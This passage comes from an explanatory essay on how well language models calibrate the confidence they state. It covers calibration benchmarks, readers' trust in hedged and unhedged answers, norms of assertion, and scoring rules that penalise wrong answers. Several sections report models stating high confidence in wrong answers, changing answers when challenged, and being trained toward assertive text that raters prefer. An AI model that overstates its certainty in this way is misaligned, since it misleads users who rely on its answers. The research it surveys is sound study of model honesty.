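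Those sets of questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed a test called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Given a person's sex and an age they have reached, a model guesses their age at death and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues compared this with the actual chance, calculated from US life tables, so luck did not affect the scores. For example, a guess about a man who has reached 80 is almost certain to be within 20 years, while a guess about a newborn is very unlikely to be within one year.

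The models' confidence averaged 34 percent with the one-year margin, but their guesses had a 10 percent chance of being right. With the 20-year margin, their confidence averaged 81 percent and their chance of being right was 92 percent. Psychologists found the same hard-easy effect in people.

The average covers two types of model that differed greatly in calibration. Five were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. Their guesses were almost equally good. On average, the best possible guesses would have been right 56.8 percent of the time, the reasoning models' guesses 54.2 percent, and the chat models' 52.8 percent. But the reasoning models' expected calibration error was 0.04 and the chat models' was 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest error, at 0.025. Claude Haiku 3, the worst, was 80 percent confident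 on average and 53 percent accurate, and its confidence barely changed with the difficulty.

Michael and colleagues calculated how quickly overconfidence grew as questions got harder. A value of 1 means that confidence stays the same as accuracy falls, and 0 means that both fall by the same amount. The average was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. Since nearly all the models' guesses were close to the best possible, subtracting these values from 1 gives roughly how far confidence fell for each point of accuracy lost. The same calculation is possible for people, using the ranges from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments and the scores from Moore and Healy's quizzes.

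| Who and on what | Fall in confidence for every 10-point fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chat models, LifeEval | about 3 points |
| People, two-choice knowledge questions | about 4 points |
| Reasoning models, LifeEval | about 8 points |
| People, estimated scores on ten-question quizzes | about 9 points |

A researcher could therefore conclude that people respond to difficulty either much less than reasoning models do or slightly more, depending on which human experiment they chose. Nobody has given LifeEval to people, which would settle the matter. The test may also favour the models, because they may have seen the life tables in training and because each question states how precise the guess must be. That precision is a clue to the question's difficulty, which the brother who says "Sydney" doesn't have.

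Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, argue that the least capable models are the most overconfident, as Kruger and Dunning claimed about people. Kimi K2, the least accurate of their four models, averaged 96 percent confidence and 23 percent accuracy. But average confidence ranged only from 86 to nearly 100 percent across the models, so the least accurate was bound to look the most overconfident, much as the weakest students were. Some of the data also look faulty. Kimi K2 got 7 percent right on a test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence ratings have a reported average of 86 and standard deviation of 41, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100.

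### Numbers that hardly move

Some models give high confidence to nearly every answer, much as Colin said "70 percent" about every quiz answer. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* reports that GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 on 232 of 237 exam questions, including 67 of the 71 it got wrong. Its high-confidence answers were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for all its answers. Gemini 2.0 Pro got only 32 questions wrong, but it was highly confident in 30 of those answers.

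A model's internal probabilities can distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* describes a test on 2,487 questions in the style of American medical exams. Every model stated confidence above 80 percent whether its answer was right or wrong, and GPT-3.5's typical rating was 100. The models' internal probabilities were also high, but were above 80 percent significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones. When a model was wrong, its probabilities were often spread over several options.

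Zhang and colleagues found only a weak link, on average, between stated and internal confidence across 30 models, though the link was stronger on easier questions. Models trained to follow instructions often stated higher confidence than others, and their calibration was worse. Zhang and colleagues compare stated confidence to a lossy channel, which loses part of the information passing through it. The remaining information can still help to rank answers, even when the stated numbers are too high.

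For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, however, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than internal probabilities. They had asked the models to reason in writing before answering, and once a model has written "the answer should be C", the probability of C as its final answer is bound to be high, whatever doubt there was earlier. Steyvers and Peters report that internal probabilities usually discriminate better than stated confidence, which can be true even where they are less well calibrated.

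### What readers believe

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well readers can judge a model's answers from its text alone. They showed each of 301 people 40 questions, along with a model's answer and explanation for each. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, had answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Readers estimated the chance that each answer was right.

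With the models' ordinary explanations, readers generally trusted the multiple-choice answers too much. They were also poor at telling which answers to trust, with an area under the curve of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right, so the excess trust may be smaller for everyday questions.

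In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Long explanations by GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words, compared with 34 for short ones. Readers trusted answers more when the explanations expressed more certainty. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation is often a sign that a person knows something about the subject, but a model can write one for any answer.

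Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence. They set two cut-offs and kept only the ratings from cases where the wording fitted, such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was below the lower cut-off. Readers' trust was then closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they did not choose better answers. When they rejected a model's multiple-choice answer, their own was right 33 percent of the time, while the model's would have been right 39 percent. They probably knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted, and knowing that an answer is doubtful helps more if readers can look up the right one.

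Other researchers are trying to make models use such wording themselves. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a procedure for rewriting answers in which every sentence has a confidence level. A first draft adds hedges suited to each level, and a second pass removes repetition and awkward phrases without changing the confidence level. This makes the text more natural, but readers may disagree about which phrases express more confidence, as they do with witnesses' statements, even if the model uses them all for the same level.

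Steyvers and Peters cite research in which language models translated words like "likely" into percentages reasonably close to those people gave on average. The models were worse than people at separating a speaker's confidence from their own estimate of whether the claim was true. If someone says a false claim is "probably" true, a model may underestimate the speaker's confidence because the claim itself is unlikely.

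Readers may also assume that a machine is surer than a person would be. Cash and colleagues cite a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which people attributed more confidence to an AI system than to other people, even when both gave the same answer. Readers might therefore be more likely to believe a chatbot's unqualified wrong answer about Canberra than the same answer from the brother.

### After a challenge

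Witnesses become surer of their choice when an officer praises it. Chatbot users also react to answers, often by asking "Are you sure?", and the model may then change its answer as well as its confidence. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) asked three models to reconsider their answers and treated keeping an answer as a sign of confidence. They also had each model score its own confidence.

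For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. When the user challenges every answer, it keeps 60 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. The answers it keeps are right 80 percent of the time, and those it abandons were right 40 percent of the time, so keeping an answer is a useful sign that it is right. But if the model replaces only 6 of the 15 wrong answers it abandons with right ones, it ends up with 66 right answers instead of 70. The user has learned which answers to check, but would have done better to keep all the original ones, including those the model changed.

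A user who challenges only the answers that look wrong will often see the model correct itself, partly because those answers were more likely to be wrong. To measure the effect of the challenge itself, researchers would need to assign praise or criticism at random to right and wrong answers, as Bell and colleagues did with witnesses.

Other kinds of prompt can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that prompts suggesting an attitude raised stated confidence but did not bring it closer to internal confidence. Xu and colleagues asked three models from 2024 to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models stated higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laymen, but their accuracy was about the same. Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet stated less confidence when playing a woman than when playing a man, while GPT-4o's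 confidence hardly differed.

These instructions came before the answer, so they are more like telling a witness how to behave than praising her choice. Still, they give users reason to be wary of a confident tone that their own prompt may have produced. Unlike police, who can't make a witness forget an officer's praise, users can start a new conversation and ask the original question again without the challenge or the role.

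### Mistakes on easy questions

When a speaker gives no sign of doubt, a listener can still decide whether to check the answer by how hard the question seems. Few people would double-check an accountant's addition of three small numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows why this habit can fail with models. Its 544 questions are easy for most people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

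Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models in late 2026. The best five got 96 to 98 percent of the questions right on a single try. The questions come in groups of four similar ones, and the average for those five fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variations. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4 percent. Even a model with a 97 percent chance of success on each independent try would get four in a row right only about 89 percent of the time.

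These figures don't show how often models make simple mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers built each group from a question that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The test also measures only whether answers are right, not how confident the models were. But listeners don't expect mistakes of this kind. Someone who has seen a model solve hard programming problems will reasonably assume that it can count mugs, as they would assume of a person who solved the same problems.

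How well a user's own sense of difficulty predicts a model's mistakes depends on the task. It would have been a good guide to ChatGPT-4's mistakes on the sketches, where the model's accuracy on each word correlated at 0.87 with people's. It would have been nearly useless for the trivia questions, because different items were hard for people and for models. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 73 percent of the models' wrong answers involved visual perception, so those models' answers about pictures deserve particular suspicion. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

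## Should models match people or meet a stricter standard

Suppose a language model answers a set of questions without hedging and gets 85 percent of them right. Whether that counts as human-level calibration depends on which people it is compared with. Average adults who said they were certain of a quiz answer were right about 80 percent of the time, so the model does a little better than they did. Confident witnesses in the laboratory study that varied distance were right 86 percent of the time if choosing a filler counts as an error, which the model roughly matches, and 98 percent of the time if it doesn't, which is well above the model's accuracy.

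A trained forecaster's job is to state probabilities that match how often events happen. To meet her standard, the model would have to write "85 percent likely" instead of stating its answer as fact. The standard for an accountable adviser also covers conduct. We expect a pharmacist who isn't sure whether two drugs are safe together to look it up before she answers, and she may lose her licence if she guesses and harms a patient.

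These people did different tasks, so the figures show only how much the human standards differ. The sensible baseline is the person the user would otherwise have asked, perhaps a brother for a pub quiz but a pharmacist for a question about drugs. Choosing that baseline doesn't settle whether a model should match the person or do better.

### What a flat statement commits a speaker to

Philosophers have long debated what property a claim must have before anyone is entitled to assert it outright, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames the question.

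Timothy Williamson argues that people should assert only what they know. Suppose a fair lottery with a million tickets has been drawn, but nobody has seen the result. If you tell a friend "Your ticket didn't win", you are almost certain to be right, yet the remark seems out of place because you don't know it. People also respond to assertions by asking "How do you know?" According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, a speaker who then answers "I think so" or "probably" normally seems to be retreating from her original claim.

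Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, argued that requiring speakers to know what they assert is too strict, and that it need only be reasonable for them to believe it. In one of her examples, Stella, a teacher, firmly believes in creationism but recognises that the evidence favours evolution. She therefore tells her students that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella doesn't believe this, so she can't know it, but she seems to have done nothing wrong. The same seems true of a man who says he has a cat at home, with no way of knowing that burglars have just taken it.

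The table applies five proposed norms to three flat statements.

| Assert only what… | "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | An outdated population figure from the best source the speaker had | "Your ticket didn't win", before anyone has seen the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| you know (Williamson) | Improper | Improper | Improper |
| is true | Improper | Improper | Proper if the ticket lost |
| it is reasonable to believe (Lackey) | Improper if the speaker has good evidence for Canberra | Proper | Disputed |
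| you believe | Proper if the speaker believes it | Proper if the speaker believes it | Proper if the speaker believes it |
| is certain (Stanley) | Improper | Improper | Improper |

Under the knowledge and truth norms, every unhedged error by a model would be a violation. Lackey's norm would allow an error that the model's sources supported, such as the old population figure, but not the answer "Sydney", because a model's training text contains plenty of evidence for Canberra. The belief norm is hard to apply until someone can say what a model believes. The certainty norm would require models, like people, to hedge nearly everything.

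Models can make flat statements even though they work with probabilities, and the lottery example doesn't show otherwise. Human memory is fallible too, yet people accept "Paris" as an answer without a hedge. The lottery speaker lacks evidence about that particular ticket, but a model that has looked up the capital of Australia has evidence about Australia. A model that just names any country's most famous city is in much the same position as the lottery speaker, and is less likely to be right.

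Researchers have also asked ordinary people to judge assertions, with conflicting results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 2013 John Turri told people about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex in her watch collection, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she has one. Most said no, which favours norms that require truth. Reuter and Brössel objected in 2019 that Maria knew the inventory was sometimes wrong, and that Turri should have asked whether she was permitted to say it. When they changed these details, most people accepted the false claim. Kneer likewise found that people accept a false claim if the speaker has good reasons for it, but not if she has only a hunch. His later study of 1,091 people in the United States, Germany and Japan had similar results. Ordinary speakers therefore seem closer to Lackey's view than to Williamson's, at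 least when they judge other people.

### Whether a model asserts anything

Some philosophers deny that models make assertions. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, propose two requirements for assertion. The system's outputs must have the function of describing the world, which developers may give them by training the model to be correct. The people who deal with the system must also be able to impose sanctions on it.

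Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that sanctions in this sense work only if listeners keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to that, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. A thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints responds to its users, but sanctions don't work on it because complaints do it no harm. Butlin and Viebahn think sanctions don't work on today's models for the same reason.

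Williams and Bayne are reluctant to dismiss chatbots so completely, because chatbots defend, explain and retract their statements much as people do. They call those statements "proto-assertions", a category based on how the ability to assert develops. Another view treats the company as the real speaker, just as a father is the real speaker when he sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. Williams and Bayne object that in a typical chat there is no obvious person in the father's role.

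A passenger who hears a gate change over an airport loudspeaker has little reason to care whether an employee or a computer announced it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses this example and the suggestion that models make only "quasi-assertions". Calling a statement a quasi-assertion does not by itself show that people learn from it differently. So whether models make real assertions matters less for how accurate an unhedged answer should be than for who is responsible for it. If nobody can sanction a model, the standard has to apply to the company that trained it.

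### The case for parity

The argument for holding models to the human standard is that people interpret a chatbot's plain statements the way they have learned to interpret other people's, so a plain statement conveys the same thing from either. If developers set a stricter standard, users lose useful answers and see so many hedges that they stop noticing them. A model should therefore make a claim without hedging whenever a person with the same evidence would.

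Readers might learn to interpret chatbots' statements differently from people's, though. Chatbots carry notices that they make mistakes, and HERA's *NIHAI*, a project on norms in conversations between people and AI, reports that people judge machines and humans by different moral standards. When fairness conflicted with the greatest overall benefit, participants in one of its studies were more inclined to want fairness from an AI system than from a person. But that finding is about what machines should do, and doesn't show whether people interpret their sentences differently.

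A German case suggests that people still expect a machine's output to have some basis in fact even when they know how the machine works. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, describe a company chairman who sued Google because typing his name brought up the suggestions "fraud" and "Scientology". The suggestions reflected what other users had searched for. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice nevertheless ruled in his favour, accepting that users expect such suggestions to have some real connection with the person.

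The argument for parity is weaker than it seems, because how often people's flat statements are true doesn't determine what those statements convey. When the brother says "Sydney", he conveys that he knows the capital, or at least has good reason to name Sydney. People who feel certain are wrong about one time in five, largely because they overrate their reasons, and listeners never agreed to that. If a model's plain statements get their meaning from human speech, the model should meet the norm that people hold each other to, which is stricter than their record. Listeners do allow for error, as a defender of parity can reply, since few would bet a house on a brother's flat answer. But his sister makes that allowance because she knows him, and a stranger to a chatbot knows much less about how far to trust it.

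A stricter standard can make hedges less useful. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and correctly judges its chance of being right at 98 percent for 600 of them, 85 percent for 300 and 50 percent for 100. If it hedges only the last group, about 57 of its 900 unhedged answers will be wrong. If it also hedges the 300, that number falls to 12, but about 305 of the 400 hedged answers will be right. The user will soon learn that hedged answers are usually right, and may then ignore the hedge on an answer that has only a 50 percent chance of being right. Using a stronger hedge for the least certain answers would help, although readers often disagree about which phrases are stronger.

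Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, compare this danger to the long terms of service that almost every customer ignores. They expect users to prefer systems that avoid needless caveats, which would give developers a reason to build them. But the same preference also discourages caveats that users need. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that the people who rate answers during training consistently prefer fluent, assertive text to hedged text. Users' preferences may well keep hedges rare, but someone still has to check whether the confidence of the unhedged statements is justified.

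### The case for a stricter standard

The argument for a stricter standard rests on differences between models and people. One model talks to a great many people, so its mistakes can recur across many conversations. Its text lacks the hesitation that warns a listener, and it faces no personal consequences for overclaiming. Models also seem capable of better calibration than people achieve.

Evans and colleagues conclude that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. A statement that is more likely true than false can still break this rule if it is expressed with much more confidence than is justified. The rule is stricter than most laws for people, which often apply only if the speaker intended to deceive, the statement caused harm, or both.

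Wachter and colleagues want companies to have a legal duty to minimise "careless speech". They use this term for text that an average user would reasonably take as factual but that has a defect such as an error, a one-sided choice of sources or a missing sign of uncertainty.

#### One client or a hundred million

To test how much the size of the audience matters, suppose two advisers are each right in 95 percent of their unhedged statements. Anna has one client, while Ben answers questions for a hundred million people. Ben misleads far more people in total, but he also helps far more, in the same proportion, and each of his clients runs the same 5 percent risk as Anna's. If 95 percent is good enough for Anna's client, it is hard to see why any one of Ben's should object.

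The value of taking care does change. Suppose an hour of checking would remove any error from an answer, and a wrong answer costs each client £1:

expected saving from checking = number of listeners × chance of being wrong × loss to each listener

Anna's hour of checking saves 5 pence on average. If all of Ben's clients ask the same question, his hour saves £5 million. Ben should therefore check much more than Anna before he answers, but the larger saving doesn't give him a reason to hedge more than she would with the same knowledge.

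The mistakes are also distributed differently. If a hundred million people each had a separate adviser with a 5 percent chance of error, about five million would hear a wrong answer to a given question, and many could find out by comparing answers with a neighbour. If Ben gets it wrong, every neighbour has heard the same wrong answer. For some harms, such as a run on a sound bank, giving everyone the same wrong answer is much worse than giving out as many scattered wrong answers.

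People share mistakes too, as Koriat found with misleading questions, and models don't always make the same ones. When Kalai and colleagues asked chatbots about a dissertation, each invented a different title. Still, about three in ten students answered Koriat's misleading questions correctly, so a listener who asked several of them would have heard some disagreement. Wachter and colleagues fear that models will reduce this variety by repeating the most common account of a subject, and that model-written text will then enter the training data of later models. They acknowledge that this harm is gradual and hard to measure. It is a good reason to worry about repeated errors, but a developer can't use it to decide how accurate an unhedged answer should be.

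#### Missing hesitation

In 2023 Celeste Kidd and Abeba Birhane argued that the human error rate is the wrong baseline for AI. People communicate doubt through phrases such as "I think" and through delays, corrections and disfluencies, while models produced fluent, confident answers with none of these. They also argued that people ask questions when unsure, which is when they are most open to a new belief. Once people have an answer, they give later evidence less weight, so a mistake stated confidently is hard to correct.

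Their description of models was too sweeping, since a model can write "I think" or state a percentage, and developers now instruct models to express doubt. Readers may also lose less than expected by not hearing a voice, because hesitation is a fairly weak guide to accuracy, and the better-informed partners in Pulford and colleagues' experiments were as persuasive when typing as when talking. But a written answer has few other ways to show doubt, so leaving out a hedge matters more than it does in speech. The same is true of an encyclopedia, and we already expect its editors to check more than a friend would.

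#### Who pays for overclaiming

A person who overclaims can lose friends, clients or a job. Evans and colleagues point out that an AI system may not care about its reputation, and that laws against falsehood often depend on what the speaker intended. Whoever deployed the system can also plausibly deny that they meant it to mislead anyone.

A company can lose customers when its model misleads people, and it can retrain the model. But customers will leave over a mistake only if they discover it, trace it to the chatbot and have somewhere else to go. Wachter and colleagues found little in European law to penalize companies when customers stay, because most duties to tell the truth apply to particular professions or public bodies. Even in the autocomplete case, the court required Google to act only after someone had reported a harmful suggestion. Unlike a passer-by giving directions, a company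 may also gain a good deal from a chatbot that people like for its confidence.

#### Whether models can do better

Some models already adjust their confidence well to a question's difficulty, while others state much the same confidence whatever the question. Evans and colleagues also argue that enforcing a high standard would have fewer drawbacks for machines than for people. Developers can test a model before release and record its statements to check later, which would amount to constant surveillance of a person. Limits on what a model may state also threaten free speech less than limits on what people may state.

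Being able to do better doesn't by itself create a duty to do so. A friend with an excellent memory isn't obliged to learn as many facts as they can. But if a company can cheaply prevent a mistake that would mislead many people, not doing so is careless by ordinary human standards. Evans and colleagues therefore judge a system by what AI of its time could have recognised, and expect the standard to rise as models improve.

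A standard set this way can also be too low. If every current model miscounted the coffee mugs in a picture, the mistake might not be negligent, even though a child could have corrected it. Users need protection from such mistakes even if no developer could have prevented them, so human performance is still a useful minimum on tasks that people find easy.

Someone also has to decide what is false. Evans and colleagues worry that governments or other powerful groups could control that decision and use it for censorship or propaganda. For questions on which informed people disagree, such as how minimum wages affect employment, they suggest penalising only overconfident statements and permitting any view with suitable caveats.

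*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes a much stricter rule for high-stakes public matters. An AI system could assert or deny a claim only if it presented a certificate, which is a set of grounds that auditors could check and the public could contest. Otherwise it would have to return "Undetermined". A model could easily produce grounds for saying that Canberra is Australia's capital. But if asked whether a policy will work, it would probably return "Undetermined" even when the evidence clearly favored one answer. A voter would learn less from that than from a careful adviser who said "probably".

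### Calibrated on average, wrong on your topic

Imagine a model that assigns 90 percent confidence to 1,000 answers and gets 900 of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. But 900 of the questions were on general subjects, where it got 837 (93 percent) right, and the other 100 were about combining medicines, where it got 63 right. A patient who asks about combining her tablets will trust the answer far too much.

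A patient can guess that a heart surgeon knows less about skin, but a chatbot has no job title to suggest where it is weak. This difference matters even if the model is no worse than human experts, as a defender of parity could argue. Kahneman and Klein found that experts, too, are more reliable on some subjects than others. Requiring a better average from the model would not necessarily help the patient either, because the developer could achieve it by improving answers on general subjects without improving the advice on medicines.

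The standard therefore has to apply within topics, though it can't apply to each question separately, because a single answer is either right or wrong. It is reasonable to require calibration on any group of questions that a developer could have identified and tested beforehand, such as questions about medicines, questions in Finnish or questions about pictures.

*The Polite Liar* describes another way for a calibrated model to mislead. A model may be right 70 percent of the time when its internal confidence is 70 percent, but still state all of those answers without qualification. Readers who believe them will be wrong three times in ten. Good internal calibration doesn't help these readers, so a standard has to cover the words they see.

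### A bar that varies

The philosophers Gerken and McKinnon think that the reasons a speaker needs to make a claim depend on the context, including what is at stake. In discussing them, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of serving a friend a curry from the freezer. You remember making it for a vegan dinner a month ago, but you aren't absolutely sure. You can tell her "There's no cheese in this" if she mildly dislikes cheese, but you shouldn't if cheese could kill her, although your evidence is the same.

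It also matters whether the listener can check a claim. A programmer can run a line of code to see whether it works, so a mistake stated without hedging may waste a minute of her time, but a patient can't safely test a dose by taking it. Evans and colleagues would also let standards differ between, say, legal information and television recommendations. They would rather not use models where mistakes do too much harm and models can't yet avoid them.

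This position explains why each of the other two sometimes seems right. Matching a well-informed friend is good enough for a film recommendation, but not for a drug dose. This position is also harder to put into practice than the others, because a model often has no information about the stakes. The host knows about the allergy, while a chatbot asked whether a sauce contains milk may not be told who will eat it. It can ask, or it can add "Check the label if anyone has an allergy." That warning is useful in an answer about ingredients, but readers would learn to skip it if it appeared under every recipe.

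Users also don't always check answers that they could verify. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, participants could pay to check their advisers, and they did so less often when the adviser was confident. A developer who lets a model answer without hedging because users can verify its answers may be relying on checks that the confident tone discourages. The standard should depend on how often users actually check, which developers can learn by studying their users.

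Evans and colleagues suggest that users could check by questioning the model further, which they call truthfulness amplification. A user might ask, for example, whether a day of her own research would change her mind much. This works only if the model answers such questions accurately and the user already suspects that she should ask.

High stakes don't always call for a hedge. Someone whose friend has stopped breathing needs a clear instruction, and qualifications could waste time. For emergencies, the extra care has to go into getting the advice right beforehand. A hedge is worth adding when it would change what the user does, such as sending her to a pharmacist.

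A variable standard applies to how people use a model as well as to the model itself. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists seven differences between human and machine judgement, including metacognition, and argues that some tasks must stay with people or institutions. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts these differences but replies that they don't settle how far to trust the arrangements in which people use models, because that also depends on interfaces, incentives and who is accountable. For example, a pharmacist may use a model through software that shows the source of each dose, and she has to check the dose before handing over the tablets. The model can reasonably be blunter with her than with a patient reading the same answer alone at home.

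## How accurate an unhedged answer should be

The accuracy required of an unhedged answer can vary with the stakes, but it still needs a number in each case so that people can test whether a model meets it. People who want chatbots to sound less sure often confuse the demand for better calibration with the demand for a higher threshold, which would require a model to be more confident than it is now before it answers without a hedge.

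A model can meet either demand without meeting the other. A well-calibrated model may still state its doubtful answers flatly. Another model may hedge every answer it rates below 99 percent, but rate its answers so badly that it hedges correct ones and states incorrect ones flatly. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe the extreme case of a model that gets every question wrong and attaches 0 percent confidence to each answer. That model is perfectly calibrated, but a reader who ignores its confidence ratings will be misled by every answer.

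### When answering pays

The threshold can be built into a scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the threshold. If p is the chance that the answer is right, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer when its chance of being right exceeds t, and otherwise say "I don't know". A threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. When t is zero there is no penalty, as in most exams, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score.

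Suppose a model faces 100 questions and accurately judges its chance of answering each one correctly. That chance is 95 percent on 40 of them, 85 percent on 20, 60 percent on another 20 and 30 percent on the last 20.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with penalty 3 | Score with penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 73 | 27 | 0 | −8 | −170 |
| Answer above 75% | 55 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
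| Answer above 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 32 | 20 |

Moving from no confidence threshold to one of 75 percent loses 18 right answers and avoids 22 wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 90 percent loses another 17 right answers and avoids only three more wrong ones. This second increase is worthwhile if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does three times as much.

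The average accuracy of unhedged answers can be higher than the confidence threshold for giving them. Above a threshold of 75 percent, the model's answers are 92 percent right, because its confidence in most of them is well above 75 percent. A developer who promises that unhedged answers will be 95 percent right on average could keep that promise even if the model states as fact some answers that have only a 50 percent chance of being right, as long as users also ask plenty of easy questions. A threshold prevents this because it applies to each answer.

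The rule works only if the model accurately estimates its chance of being right. If the model above estimated an 80 percent chance on the questions where its real chance was 60 percent, it would answer them too under the 75 percent threshold, make 13 errors instead of 5, and score 28 instead of 40. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes an equivalent rule as an incentive, and an incentive can't ensure that a model's estimates are accurate.

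The rule also leaves out hedged answers. Suppose a needless hedge on a right answer costs the reader an amount a, perhaps a minute of checking, and a hedge on a wrong answer saves her an amount b. Dropping the hedge then pays when p × a is greater than (1 − p) × b, which means

chance of being right > b / (a + b)

If hedging a wrong answer helps the reader nine times as much as hedging a right one hurts her, the threshold is again 90 percent. But a hedge hurts her less than silence would, because she still sees the answer. In the example, the 60 questions below the threshold include 35 that the model would have got right.

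### Telling the model the penalty

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of tests that developers already use. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) They took the idea from human exams. India's JEE, an engineering entrance exam, and earlier versions of the American SAT deducted marks for wrong answers and told candidates so. Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten popular model tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

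Penalizing errors can reverse the ranking of two models, as it does for OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If each right answer earns 1 point and each error loses 1, o4-mini scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so it had trailed because it declined more questions, not because it could answer fewer correctly.

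In February 2026 the researchers gave the same questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced, and stated confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At the two highest thresholds, where the penalties for a wrong answer were 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by saying "I don't know" every time. The researchers also tried a simple remedy: a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. This lowered Gemini's plain accuracy from 71 to 61 percent, which would discourage a developer from adopting it, but it raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 when the stated penalty was 1.

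A model can decline many questions without following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20 percent of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar test with penalties for wrong answers, and Moon reports that the rate also hardly changed there as the penalty grew.

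Training did not reliably fix this. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3, on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at 0.75, where it answered about 1 percent of questions. When the prompt also included "Keep your reply to a few words", the model answered more than 93 percent. Larger models may well do better, since the four leading ones at least declined more often as the threshold rose. A test should still vary the threshold and the wording separately, because either could cause a high rate of "I don't know" at one setting.

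### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Some public benchmarks now deduct points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced one with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in business, health, law and other fields. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be right. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 percent.

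Those two figures imply that the model got about 12 percent of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered another 9 percent. When it gave a full answer, it was right about 87 percent of the time. That accuracy works well with a penalty of 1 point per error, but with a penalty of 9 points, the same answers would score about −29. The model might have declined more questions if it had known about the larger penalty.

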